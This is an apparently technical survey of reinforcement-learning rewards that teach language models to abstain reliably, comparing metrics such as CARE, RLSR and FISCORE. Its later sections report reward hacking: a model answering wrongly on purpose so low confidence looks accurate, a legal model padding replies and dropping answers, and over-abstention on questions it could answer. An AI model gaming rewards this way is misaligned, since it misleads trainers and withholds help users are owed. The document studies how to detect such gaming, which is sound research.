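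When the model can abstain, filtering by correctness is no longer equivalent to filtering by differences in reward. A group of four wrong answers and four abstentions has no correct reply, so the condition in the formula discards it. At λ = 3 its rewards are −3 and 0, and its advantages would be −1 for the errors and +1 for the abstentions. Such groups come from questions that the model cannot answer, and they provide the clearest signal that it should abstain. DAPO with an error-penalised reward therefore has to filter by differences in reward, or it will remove the examples from which the model could learn when to say "I don't know".

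## From a metric over many questions to a reward for one answer

GRPO needs a reward for every answer, but a reliability metric produces one number for a whole test. Some metrics are averages of scores that each answer earns on its own, so those scores can serve as the rewards. Set metrics have no such scores because each answer's contribution depends on the other answers. The trainer therefore has to choose a rule for dividing the credit among them. Two rules that agree about the whole test can still push a single answer in opposite directions.

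### Metrics that are plain averages

The error-penalised score on a test of N questions is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N,

where each s is +1, 0 or −λ. Replacing an abstention with a correct answer raises the score by 1/N, and replacing it with a wrong answer lowers the score by λ/N, whatever the model did on the other questions. The gradient of the expected average is also the average of the gradients for the separate questions. A trainer can therefore use s as the reward for a single reply and lose nothing.

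Accuracy, coverage and the weighted truthfulness score of Wei and colleagues split into per-question terms in the same way. So does the reliability score of Xu and colleagues if its weight α is fixed. When they set α equal to coverage, the formula includes the square of coverage, so the value of one more answer depends on how many answers the model already gives. Ratios have a similar problem, because each answer changes both the numerator and the denominator.

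### Rewarding accuracy among answered questions

Suppose that a trainer rewarded accuracy among answered questions directly. The arithmetic below is an illustration and comes from no published experiment.

Let a model have given n answers with accuracy A, so that nA of them are correct. Now add one more answer, which has probability p of being correct. The expected change in the metric is

(nA + p)/(n + 1) − A = (p − A)/(n + 1).

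The new answer raises the expected metric only if p is greater than A. In the earlier example of four models, model B gave 40 answers and got 38 right, so n = 40 and A = 0.95. One more correct answer would raise its accuracy among answered questions to 39/41, or 95.1%, and one more wrong answer would lower it to 38/41, or 92.7%. The loss is 19 times the gain. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct would change the metric by an expected (0.90 − 0.95)/41, or about −0.0012, so the reward discourages it. Under the error-penalised score at λ = 3, the same answer has an expected value of +0.6 points.

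This reward is in effect an error-penalised score with an answering threshold of A, which implies an error penalty of A/(1 − A). Both rise as the metric improves. The penalty is 1.5 for a model that is right 60% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

The average also rises each time the model drops its below-average answers, so answers that were above it can fall below it. For example, a model might be right on five questions with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. Their average is 0.848, so dropping the last two raises the metric to 0.947. Now 0.90 is below the average, and dropping it raises the metric to 0.97. That puts 0.95 below the average, and dropping it leaves a single answer and a score of 0.99. The model with the best score therefore answers almost no questions, like model C in the earlier example, which answered one out of a hundred.

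### The changing price of an error under F1_rel

F1_rel, the harmonic mean of an F1 score for answering and one for abstaining, does not reward a model for always abstaining, but it is also computed over a set of questions. Suppose the initial model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The trained model answers 50 of those correctly and abstains on the other 10. Of the 40 unknown questions, it abstains on 30 and answers 10 incorrectly. Its F1_rel is 0.789. If it gives a wrong answer to one of the 10 known questions instead of abstaining, F1_rel rises to 0.792.

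This is because a needless abstention lowers both component scores, whereas a wrong answer to a known question lowers only the score for answering, though by more. It follows from An and Xu's formula that replacing the abstention with the wrong answer raises F1_rel when the model has more correct answers on known questions than abstentions on unknown ones, and lowers it when the model has fewer. The effect of the same error therefore depends on the rest of the test. An and Xu note that F1_rel falls when any kind of error becomes more frequent. This is true if the other counts are held fixed, but on a fixed set of questions an extra wrong answer replaces another response, so the other counts cannot all stay the same.

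### Coverage at fixed risk and the area under the curve

Accuracy among answered questions rewards abstaining because it doesn't measure coverage. Coverage at fixed risk instead lets the user set a limit on selective risk, and measures the largest share of questions the model can answer within that limit. It applies to models that state a confidence with each answer, so that a user can accept the answers above a threshold and discard the rest.

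For example, the ten answers below are in order of confidence. For each answer, the last row gives the selective risk if the user accepts it and all those to its left.

| Stated confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

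Coverage is 30% at 5% risk, with a threshold of 0.90, and 60% at 20% risk, with a threshold of 0.74. If the most confident answer had been wrong, no threshold would bring the risk below 33%, and both coverage figures would drop to zero, even though the other nine answers are the same.

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) summarises all thresholds, and lower is better. For a finite test, AURC is the average of the bottom row, here 18.9%. It changes less abruptly than coverage at a fixed risk, but an answer's effect on it still depends on where the answer ranks among the others.

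Giving every reply in such a pool the metric of the whole pool as its reward would provide GRPO with no learning signal, because all the replies to a question would have the same reward and an advantage of zero. A better candidate is the reply's marginal contribution, which is the metric with the reply minus the metric without it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, for the same reason that a leave-one-out baseline does. But in a pool of several hundred replies, a single reply usually either leaves coverage at 5% risk unchanged or makes it jump, so the signal is poor. Recent methods mostly base the reward on the reply's own position in the pool, which is easier to learn from.

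### CARE: rewards from a threshold

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a reward based on coverage at fixed risk, which they call CARE (cross-question abstention reward estimation). The model writes an answer and then a confidence between 0 and 1. In their mathematics runs, each graphics processor (GPU) samples 32 replies to each of 12 questions and pools all 384. A program sorts the pool by confidence and finds the threshold τ that gives the largest coverage at each of seven risk limits from 0 to 25%. For each limit, a reply with confidence c then earns

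(2y − 1) × sign(c − τ) × (c − τ)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct answers earn a positive reward above the threshold and a negative one below it, and wrong answers the reverse. With τ = 0.5, for example, a correct answer earns +0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3.

The same reply can earn rewards of opposite sign at different risk limits. In the table of ten answers, the wrong answer at 0.86 lies below the zero-risk threshold of 0.90 and earns +0.0016. At 20% risk, it lies above the threshold of 0.74 and earns −0.0144.

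Rodriguez and Rohrbach motivate this design by criticising rewards that compare each confidence with its own answer's correctness. They argue that such rewards push confidence towards 0 and 1, erasing the distinctions a user needs to choose a threshold. Their coverage reward tends to do the same when used alone. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the thresholds are fixed, its expected reward is (2q − 1) times a quantity that rises with the confidence c. The best confidence is therefore 1 if q is above one half and 0 if q is below it, at every risk limit. For example, an answer that is 60% likely to be correct gets its highest expected reward at confidence 1, as does one that is 99% likely.

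CARE counters this with two diversity rewards. The entropy reward divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 bins, then rewards confidences in bins that hold less than 1% of the pool and penalises those in fuller bins. The uniqueness reward is 1 minus twice the share of the pool whose confidence lies within 0.01 of the reply's own. Together they discourage crowding at the top of the scale, so the highest confidence is no longer the best choice for every answer that is more likely right than wrong. The answers most likely to be right gain most from high confidence, so the combination can sort answers even though the coverage reward alone would cluster them.

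The full reward also gives a weight of 0.5 to a correct answer, 0.5 to the right format, and 0.1 to a confidence term from an earlier method, RLCR, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the answer's correctness. The two diversity rewards have a weight of 0.1 each, and the seven coverage terms share another 0.1. At τ = 0.9, a wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0.81 from the coverage formula, while a correct answer with confidence 1 earns 0.01. The accuracy reward has to outweigh that difference, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that carelessly increasing the coverage weight can teach a model to give "terrible answers with confidence 0".

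### RLSR and ORCE: rewards from a ranking

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, target AURC with a method called RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward). They start from a way of writing AURC in which each wrong answer counts once, with a weight that depends on its rank. In a pool of N answers, the answer that is r-th from the bottom in confidence has the weight

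1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

With ten answers, the weight is 0.10 for the least confident and 2.93 for the most confident. The four wrong answers in the table have weights of 1.10, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.10. Adding these and dividing by ten gives 18.9%, the same AURC as before.

The obvious reward would be zero for a correct answer and minus the answer's weight for a wrong one. Luo and colleagues reject it because correct answers would get no signal, and a lucky guess would count the same as a confident correct answer. A worse problem is that the model would maximise its expected reward by always reporting the lowest confidence in the pool, even for answers that are very likely to be correct. For example, an answer that is 95% likely to be correct would have an expected reward of −0.05 times its weight, which is highest when the weight is smallest.

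RLSR instead rewards a correct answer with its weight and a wrong answer with minus its weight. The average of these rewards over the pool is 1 − 2 × AURC, so both versions order any two pools of the same size identically. But for a single answer, RLSR's expected reward is (2q − 1) times the weight, so an answer that is more likely right than wrong earns most at the top of the confidence ranking. CARE's coverage reward creates the same all-or-nothing incentive, but RLSR has no diversity rewards to offset it.

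Pooled rewards also help GRPO learn from groups in which the replies are all correct or all wrong. Such a group gives no update if the reward depends only on correctness. Under RLSR, its replies usually differ in confidence and therefore in reward, so the model can still learn to be less confident in its mistakes.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, also align the order of a model's stated confidences. Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe the method as training a separate confidence model on pairs of predictions, in which the preferred prediction is the one that contributes more to the correlation between confidence and success rate across questions. This contribution is close to the marginal contribution described above. They object that one prediction's contribution to a statistic over the whole set is a diluted signal.

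### Results and disagreements

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks and five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. They also built the reward designs of RLSR and ORCE into their own GRPO training. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Coverage at 5% risk, mathematics | AURC, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Coverage at 5% risk, other subjects | Accuracy, other subjects |
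|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 42.4 | 12.5 | 73.1 | 15.9 | 53.6 |
| CARE without coverage rewards | 16.3 | 19.3 | 72.4 | 4.6 | 55.7 |
| RLCR | 0.8 | 19.3 | 73.1 | 4.9 | 56.6 |
| RLSR | 0.0 | 21.7 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 43.9 |
| ORCE (adapted) | 0.0 | 23.6 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 56.8 |

The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% is the paper's main result, and part of it comes from ties. A user who sets a confidence threshold must accept or discard all answers with the same confidence together, and models trained with RLCR almost always state confidence to one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9. On the benchmark that matches the training data, RLCR's coverage is 0.1% at a risk limit of 15% and 68.3% at a limit of 20%, and no threshold gives a coverage in between. The second row of the table helps separate the effect of breaking ties from that of ranking answers better. Diversity rewards without coverage rewards raise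 coverage at 5% risk to 16.3% but leave AURC the same as RLCR's, so the extra decimals let the model meet a strict risk limit on some questions without improving the overall ranking. Adding the coverage rewards improves the ranking too, lowering AURC to 12.5%.

A simpler but more resource-intensive approach performs almost as well. It takes the confidence from a second network, trained only to judge whether the first one's answers are correct. This gave a coverage of 33.6% at 5% risk and an AURC of 12.8%, but the second network generalised badly, with a coverage of 1.5% outside mathematics.

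CARE's accuracy outside mathematics was 53.6%, lower than RLCR's 56.6%. It's hard to say whether CARE caused this difference. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, CARE had the higher accuracy outside the training domain, at 58.0% against 56.2%. When they dropped single terms from CARE's reward, the mathematics-trained model's accuracy outside mathematics went as high as 60.2%, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. On a smaller model from the Gemma family, CARE's coverage on mathematics was only 0.7% at 5% risk, but 37.7% at 10% risk, where RLCR still had none.

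The choice of pool had as large an effect as the choice of reward.

| Pool for CARE's rewards | Replies | Coverage at 5% risk, mathematics | AURC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 32 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| One GPU's share of the batch | 384 | 42.4 | 12.5 |
| The whole batch | 2,304 | 28.7 | 13.3 |
| Buffer with older replies | 5,000 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| Buffer with older replies | 10,000 | 0.0 | 33.9 |

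In a small pool, one confident error can move the threshold a long way. A buffer of replies from earlier updates gives a steadier threshold, but one that reflects older versions of the model. Rodriguez and Rohrbach conclude that fresh samples matter more than many samples. This is plausible, but the stale pools were also the largest, so the experiment does not separate the effect of age from that of size. Luo and colleagues used only fresh replies and found a milder effect. When they cut the pool from 1,536 to 512 replies, AURC barely changed on the training domain (0.44 to 0.45) but worsened elsewhere (0.41 to 0.48).

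The two teams got conflicting results for RLSR. Luo and colleagues, who also used Qwen2.5-7B, found that RLSR had a lower AURC than RLCR after training on a modified HotpotQA (0.44 against 0.51) and after training on mathematics (0.24 against 0.26). Among questions that every method got right or every method got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 for correct answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that RLSR did worse than RLCR in both training domains.

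Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute RLSR's weak results to its using only ranks, which carry less information than distances from a threshold. The incentive to claim top confidence for every answer that is probably correct may also have produced ties. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach ran RLSR's reward with their own training settings, and their version of ORCE drops the separate confidence model, so neither result tests the method as published. Each team found its own reward best, and no third party has compared them yet.

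A low AURC does not guarantee that a model is useful at the risk a user can tolerate, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They applied the models trained on HotpotQA to MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and chose thresholds on one half of the questions to reach at least 75% accuracy. On the other half, which had 1,273 questions, RLSR answered 3.0% and got 78.9% of those right (about 30 of 38), while RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (about 13 of 18). These are too few answers to rank the methods.

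### Several attempts at one question

CARE and RLSR pool replies to different questions, but a set metric can also cover several attempts at the same question. The best-known example is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. It suits programming and formal mathematics, where a test suite or a proof checker can identify a correct attempt.

Pass@k over a whole test is the average of one score per question, so it can be divided among questions but not among the attempts at each question. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of being correct, pass@k for a question equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A correct attempt raises the score only when the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For k = 8, the others all fail about 8% of the time when p is 0.3, and about once in 78,000 times when p is 0.8. Rewarding pass@8 would therefore give almost no weight to making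 a model more reliable on questions it already usually answers correctly.

Optimising pass@k can also lower a reliability metric. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, exactly one of which is correct, and the model's evidence gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With two attempts, giving the likelier answer both times yields an expected pass@2 of 0.7, while giving each answer once yields 1. Under the error-penalised score at λ = 1, the first strategy earns an average of 0.4 points per attempt and the second earns 0, because its correct answer and its wrong answer cancel out.

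A confidence reward can also be computed from attempts at a single question. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same prompt and applies a penalty whenever the correct attempt's confidence does not exceed the incorrect one's by a set margin. If the margin were 0.2, and the correct attempt had confidence 0.7 and the incorrect one 0.6, the penalty would be 0.1. When all attempts are correct or all are incorrect, there is no pair to compare, so the penalty is zero.

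Such a penalty teaches a model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones, but it does not make the model's confidence comparable across questions. A model could state 0.9 for correct and 0.6 for wrong attempts at one question, and 0.4 and 0.1 at another. It would incur no penalty, yet a user who applies one threshold to all questions could not accept its correct attempts at the second question without also accepting its errors on the first. The lack of comparison across questions may partly explain why CARE failed with a pool of 32 replies to a single question, though a pool of that size is also very noisy.

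### FISCORE: judged by one score, trained on another

An and Xu evaluate their training method, FISCORE (fine-grained semantic confidence reward), with F1_rel, but the confidence reward they use in training depends instead on agreement among the model's answers to one question. The model writes ten replies, each with an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A second language model, which judges whether one text implies another, groups the answers that mean the same. A reply marked "sure" earns a confidence reward of 1 if its answer belongs to a group of five or more, and a reply marked "unsure" earns 1 if its group is smaller. Otherwise the confidence reward is 0. Separate rewards for a correct answer and for the right format have weights of 4 and 2, and the confidence reward has a weight of 1.

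The confidence reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A model can earn it by being sure of a mistake that it makes in eight out of ten attempts, or by giving ten different wrong answers and marking each one "unsure". When An and Xu trained the model without the accuracy reward, it came to abstain on almost all questions. Its F1 score was high for abstaining and near zero for answering. They attribute this to the model being rewarded for wrong answers with low confidence. Reliability, measured by F1_rel, improved as they increased the weight of the accuracy reward.

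The choice of training questions also affects how often the model abstains. An and Xu removed questions on which the initial model's answers mostly agreed, because these would have taught it to say "sure" too readily. F1_rel does not determine where to set this cutoff, and it gives no reason why agreement in half of the attempts should be enough for an answer.

Training used Pararel, a set of questions about simple factual relations, and testing used Pararel and three other datasets. The table gives F1_rel, multiplied by 100, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GRPO-SE uses the same algorithm as FISCORE but takes its signal from the overall spread of the sampled answers rather than from a judgement of each reply. The prompted model had no additional training, only examples and an instruction to say whether it was sure.

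| Method | Pararel (training domain) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 80.2 | 59.9 | 39.9 | 49.2 |
| R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| GRPO-SE | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| FISCORE | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

FISCORE scored lower than all three alternatives in the training domain and higher than them everywhere else. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, it again scored lower than R-Tuning on Pararel (74.3 against 79.0) but had the highest score of any method on the other three datasets.

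R-Tuning has an advantage on Pararel because it teaches the model to abstain on questions that the initial model got wrong, and F1_rel counts those abstentions as correct. This match with the metric helped in the training domain but not on other datasets. The reward is only one possible cause of this difference, since R-Tuning imitates fixed target answers while both GRPO methods learn from the model's own replies. FISCORE's score on Pararel also leaves out the questions that the model learned to answer during training, because F1_rel has no cell for them.

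## What counts as exploiting the reward, and how to detect it

A model exploits a reward when it raises the reward through behaviour that does not serve the trainer's purpose in choosing it. An and Xu's model did this when they trained it without the accuracy reward, learning to abstain on almost every question. Other cases are harder to judge because abstaining is sometimes right and training can go wrong even when the reward is sound.

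### A definition from reinforcement learning

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is what the training algorithm receives. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. A move from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the real outcome worse.

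Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because no fixed plan scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

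The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the owner's true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic every day scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem.

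Language models sample their outputs at random, so the result matters for reliability metrics. The error-penalised scores at λ = 1 and λ = 3 are a hackable pair because, in the earlier example, model A beats model D, which abstains on everything, at λ = 1 but loses to it at λ = 3.

By this standard almost every training reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. The definition also concerns a pair of rewards, not whether hacking occurred in a particular training run. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test for that. Reward hacking has occurred if the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, usually the starting model, but a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback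 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The test is easy to apply because it needs only a measurement before and after training, but it misses a model that improves overall while exploiting the reward on some questions.

### Wrong metric, wrong reward or failed training

Sometimes the metric leaves out something users want. For example, accuracy among answered questions does not measure coverage, the share of questions answered. Skalse and colleagues mention a human parallel in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective. In such cases the reward and the metric rise together, so comparing them does not reveal the exploitation.

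In other cases the metric is sound, but the training reward differs from it. For instance, FISCORE's confidence reward depends on agreement among answers, while the metric depends on correctness. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe another example, which they call "confidence reward hacking", where a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence looks accurate. A trainer who tracks the metric during training can see the reward diverge from it.

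Training can also move away from the best policy even when the metric is sound and serves as the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that drift towards refusing every question under the error-penalised score. The models' average reward rises towards zero while coverage collapses. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse early in training with rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

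This drift is probably not exploitation. It doesn't meet the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because a reward can't be hackable with respect to itself. It also fails the *Correlated Proxies* test, because the true reward went up. It looks like exploitation because the reward rises while the model becomes useless.

In the earlier example, changing model A into model D at λ = 3 gains 120 points by dropping 40 wrong answers and loses 60 by dropping 60 correct ones. The rise in reward comes from dropping the wrong answers. Dropping the correct answers is the useless part of the change, and it lowers the reward, whereas in true exploitation the useless behaviour raises it. A practical test is to imagine undoing the useless behaviour while everything else stays the same. If the reward would fall, the model is exploiting it. If the reward would rise, training has failed to find a better policy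 that the reward already favours.

The distinction matters because exploitation requires a different reward, whereas failed training requires a different algorithm or starting model. If most users would rather have A, with its 60 correct answers, than D, then λ = 3 was the wrong metric, because those users don't weigh an error three times as heavily as a correct answer. The distinction can also be unclear. Che and colleagues argue that group normalisation can make training behave as if the trainer had chosen a different penalty.

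### Abstentions that are hard to classify

Abstaining on a question is warranted caution if the model's probability p of answering correctly is below the answering threshold, and over-abstention if p is above it. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, abstaining lowers its expected score by 0.2 points at λ = 1 and raises it by 0.6 points at λ = 3. A claim that a model over-abstains therefore means little without a value for λ.

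Many evaluations use cruder criteria for when a model should abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports the share of answerable questions on which a model says "I don't know", whether or not the model could have found the answer. Zhang and colleagues take each model's ability into account. In their task of recognising dishes in photographs, abstaining counts as right only if the model does not rank the correct dish first and also fails in all ten independent attempts. If a model recognises a dish in one attempt out of ten on average, abstaining will usually count as wrong, although naming the dish would lose 0.8 points on average even at λ = 1.

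Over-abstention is exploitation only when it increases the reward. If the reward is accuracy among answered questions, a model can increase it by declining to answer a question it would probably get right. The error-penalised score never rewards over-abstention, so when a model over-abstains under it, training has gone wrong in some other way.

When a long reply never commits to an answer, the scorer finds none and typically gives it the same zero as an abstention. But the reader doesn't learn that the model lacks an answer, and may mistake several paragraphs of confident prose for advice.

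Whether a hedged answer such as "It is probably Sydney, though I can't be certain" counts as an abstention depends on the grader. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests questions that citizens might ask a government, also counts replies that give general or probable information when the question asked for specifics.

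Suppose a grader marks hedged answers as correct when they are right and as abstentions when they are wrong. If an answer is right with probability p and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, hedging has an expected score of p, a plain answer has p − (1 − p)λ, and an abstention has 0. Hedging would never have a lower expected score than either, so the model would learn to hedge everything. This would exploit the grader, because the model's errors would disappear from the score while readers got the same wrong answers with a disclaimer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* avoids this loophole by removing everything it labels an abstention before it checks correctness, so a hedged right answer scores nothing, though a hedged wrong answer is still not penalised.

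### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a bad reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on 476 yes/no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Each group had eight replies, and the KL anchor had a β of 0.02. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in a reply, not on whether the answer was correct. They measured each count in standard deviations from the starting model's average, capped it at three, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

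They then tested the model on 320 other questions, 20 from each of 16 tasks. They prompted it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The counts and error-penalised scores in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 (50.0%) | 23 (7.2%) |
| Replies in the answer format | 288 (90.0%) | 35 (10.9%) |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 55.6% | 65.7% |
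| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |
| Points per 100 questions at λ = 1 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Points per 100 questions at λ = 3 | −70.0 | −4.1 |

Accuracy fell in all 16 tasks, and in nine of them it fell to zero. The third row shows an improvement of ten percentage points, but it leaves out the 285 questions without an answer, so it does not reflect the loss of 137 correct answers.

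The rise is weak evidence even about the remaining answers. There are only 35 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. Sahoo and Shenk treat the rise only as a hint that the model kept its ability.

Sahoo and Shenk also leave open whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. The average reply grew from 136 tokens at the start to about 250 in the second half of training. Since the answer had to come last, the limit may have cut it off. In an earlier abstract, Sahoo and Shenk called the collapse strategic, arguing that the model had learned that wordy non-answers score higher.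 They drop this claim in the later version and note that a test with a higher limit would settle the matter, but they have not run one. They also trained with only one random seed.

The paper also proves that never answering is optimal under any reward for surface features that does not penalise it, because the answer line does not affect the reward and sometimes giving a short answer loses reward for length. The proof is correct, but a long essay that ends in "Answer: Yes" earns as much as one that ends without an answer. The proof therefore explains why the policy had no incentive to keep the answer line, but the token limit is the likelier reason that the line disappeared. The padding is clearly exploitation, since removing it would lower the reward, but the missing answers may be only a side effect.

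The last two rows of the table show that a trainer would not have learned from the error-penalised score that the model had stopped giving usable replies. At λ = 1 the score barely changes after the collapse, because a model that guesses on yes/no questions and a model that says nothing both score about zero. At λ = 3 the score improves by 66 points. This rise is correct by the metric, because at that penalty silence is the better policy for a model that is hardly better than a coin toss.

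To detect this failure, Sahoo and Shenk scored how lawyerly each reply looked. The score depended almost entirely on the reply's length, which the training reward also increased. After training, nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good replies from bad ones.

The earlier abstract also reported that a second detector found 89.3% of the trained model's citations implausible. According to the later version, the average plausibility was only 10.7% because replies without any citation had counted as zero. All 12 case names that the program extracted passed the check, which requires little more than three letters in each party's name.

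They suggest three remedies but tested none of them. The first is to add a reward for correctness. They estimate that its weight must exceed about 2 before a bare answer, if certain to be correct, can compete with a typical padded reply. For a model that is right 55.6% of the time, the expected value of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one is 0.11, so the weight would have to be about 18. The other two remedies, which are easier, are to ask for the answer first and to stop rewarding length beyond what fits.

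### Perfect format, wrong answers

In a small experiment, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 100 school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for putting its final answer inside a pair of tags. After 100 steps, the share of replies in the right format had risen from 0.438 to 1.000, and accuracy had fallen from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the fall in accuracy had happened by step 20, when the format score was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060.

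When the reward combined accuracy and format, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. These are single runs, but the fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is large enough to show that a format reward can destroy most of an ability the model already had.

The legal model gave almost no answers, while the mathematics model answered every time and was nearly always wrong. Measuring coverage would reveal only the first failure. Measuring accuracy would reveal both, but a model that had learned to abstain where it should would also score lower, so detecting exploitation takes several checks.

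### Coverage and the all-abstain policy

The easiest check is to report coverage beside the score at every stage of training. A sudden drop in coverage is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the new abstentions are warranted.

Coverage can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open model families with three to eight billion weights. The prompt stated the scoring rule, including the answering threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the threshold, which Moon could detect only by measuring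 coverage at several thresholds.

A second easy check is to compare the model with the all-abstain policy, which always scores 0. At a threshold of 0.75 (λ = 3), all 12 of Moon's models scored below zero without the extra line, between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question. Some abstained on about 5% of the questions and others on as many as 70%, so a negative score doesn't show whether a model answers too much or chooses the wrong questions to answer.

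A score just above zero needs the same care. Moon fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model scored +0.004 and answered about 1% of the questions, so it had practically become the all-abstain policy. For the same reason, a reward curve that climbs from below zero and flattens out at zero during reinforcement learning is a warning sign.

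### What the starting model knew

Splitting the results by what the model could answer before training helps separate warranted caution from over-abstention. Wei and colleagues tracked abstention during training for separate groups of questions and found that it rose in one group and fell in another. A single overall rate would have averaged the two changes. The split shows clear over-abstention in Moon's fine-tuned model, which abstained on 94–95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated probability above 0.75.

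The method's weakness is that chance alone can make a model seem to have forgotten answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. One attempt at each marks about 50 of them as known. If the same model tries again with no training in between, it will get about 25 of those wrong and seem to have forgotten a quarter of the test. Making ten attempts per question, as Zhang and colleagues did for their labels, reduces the problem but takes ten times as much computation.

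### Forced answers

A forced-answer test repeats the questions a model abstained on, this time without the option to abstain, and scores the answers. If the share of correct answers is above the answering threshold, the model was losing points by abstaining on those questions as a group.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran such a test on three commercial models with 1,000 true/false logic questions that all had definite answers. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Without that option, they got about 66% of the same questions right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 66% means it knew about a third of them.

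Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions come from a bias rather than inability. Whether the models abstained too often depends on the penalty λ. Answering would have earned 0.32 points per question at λ = 1 but lost 0.36 at λ = 3. Asking the models why they abstained could not replace the test, because they attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable.

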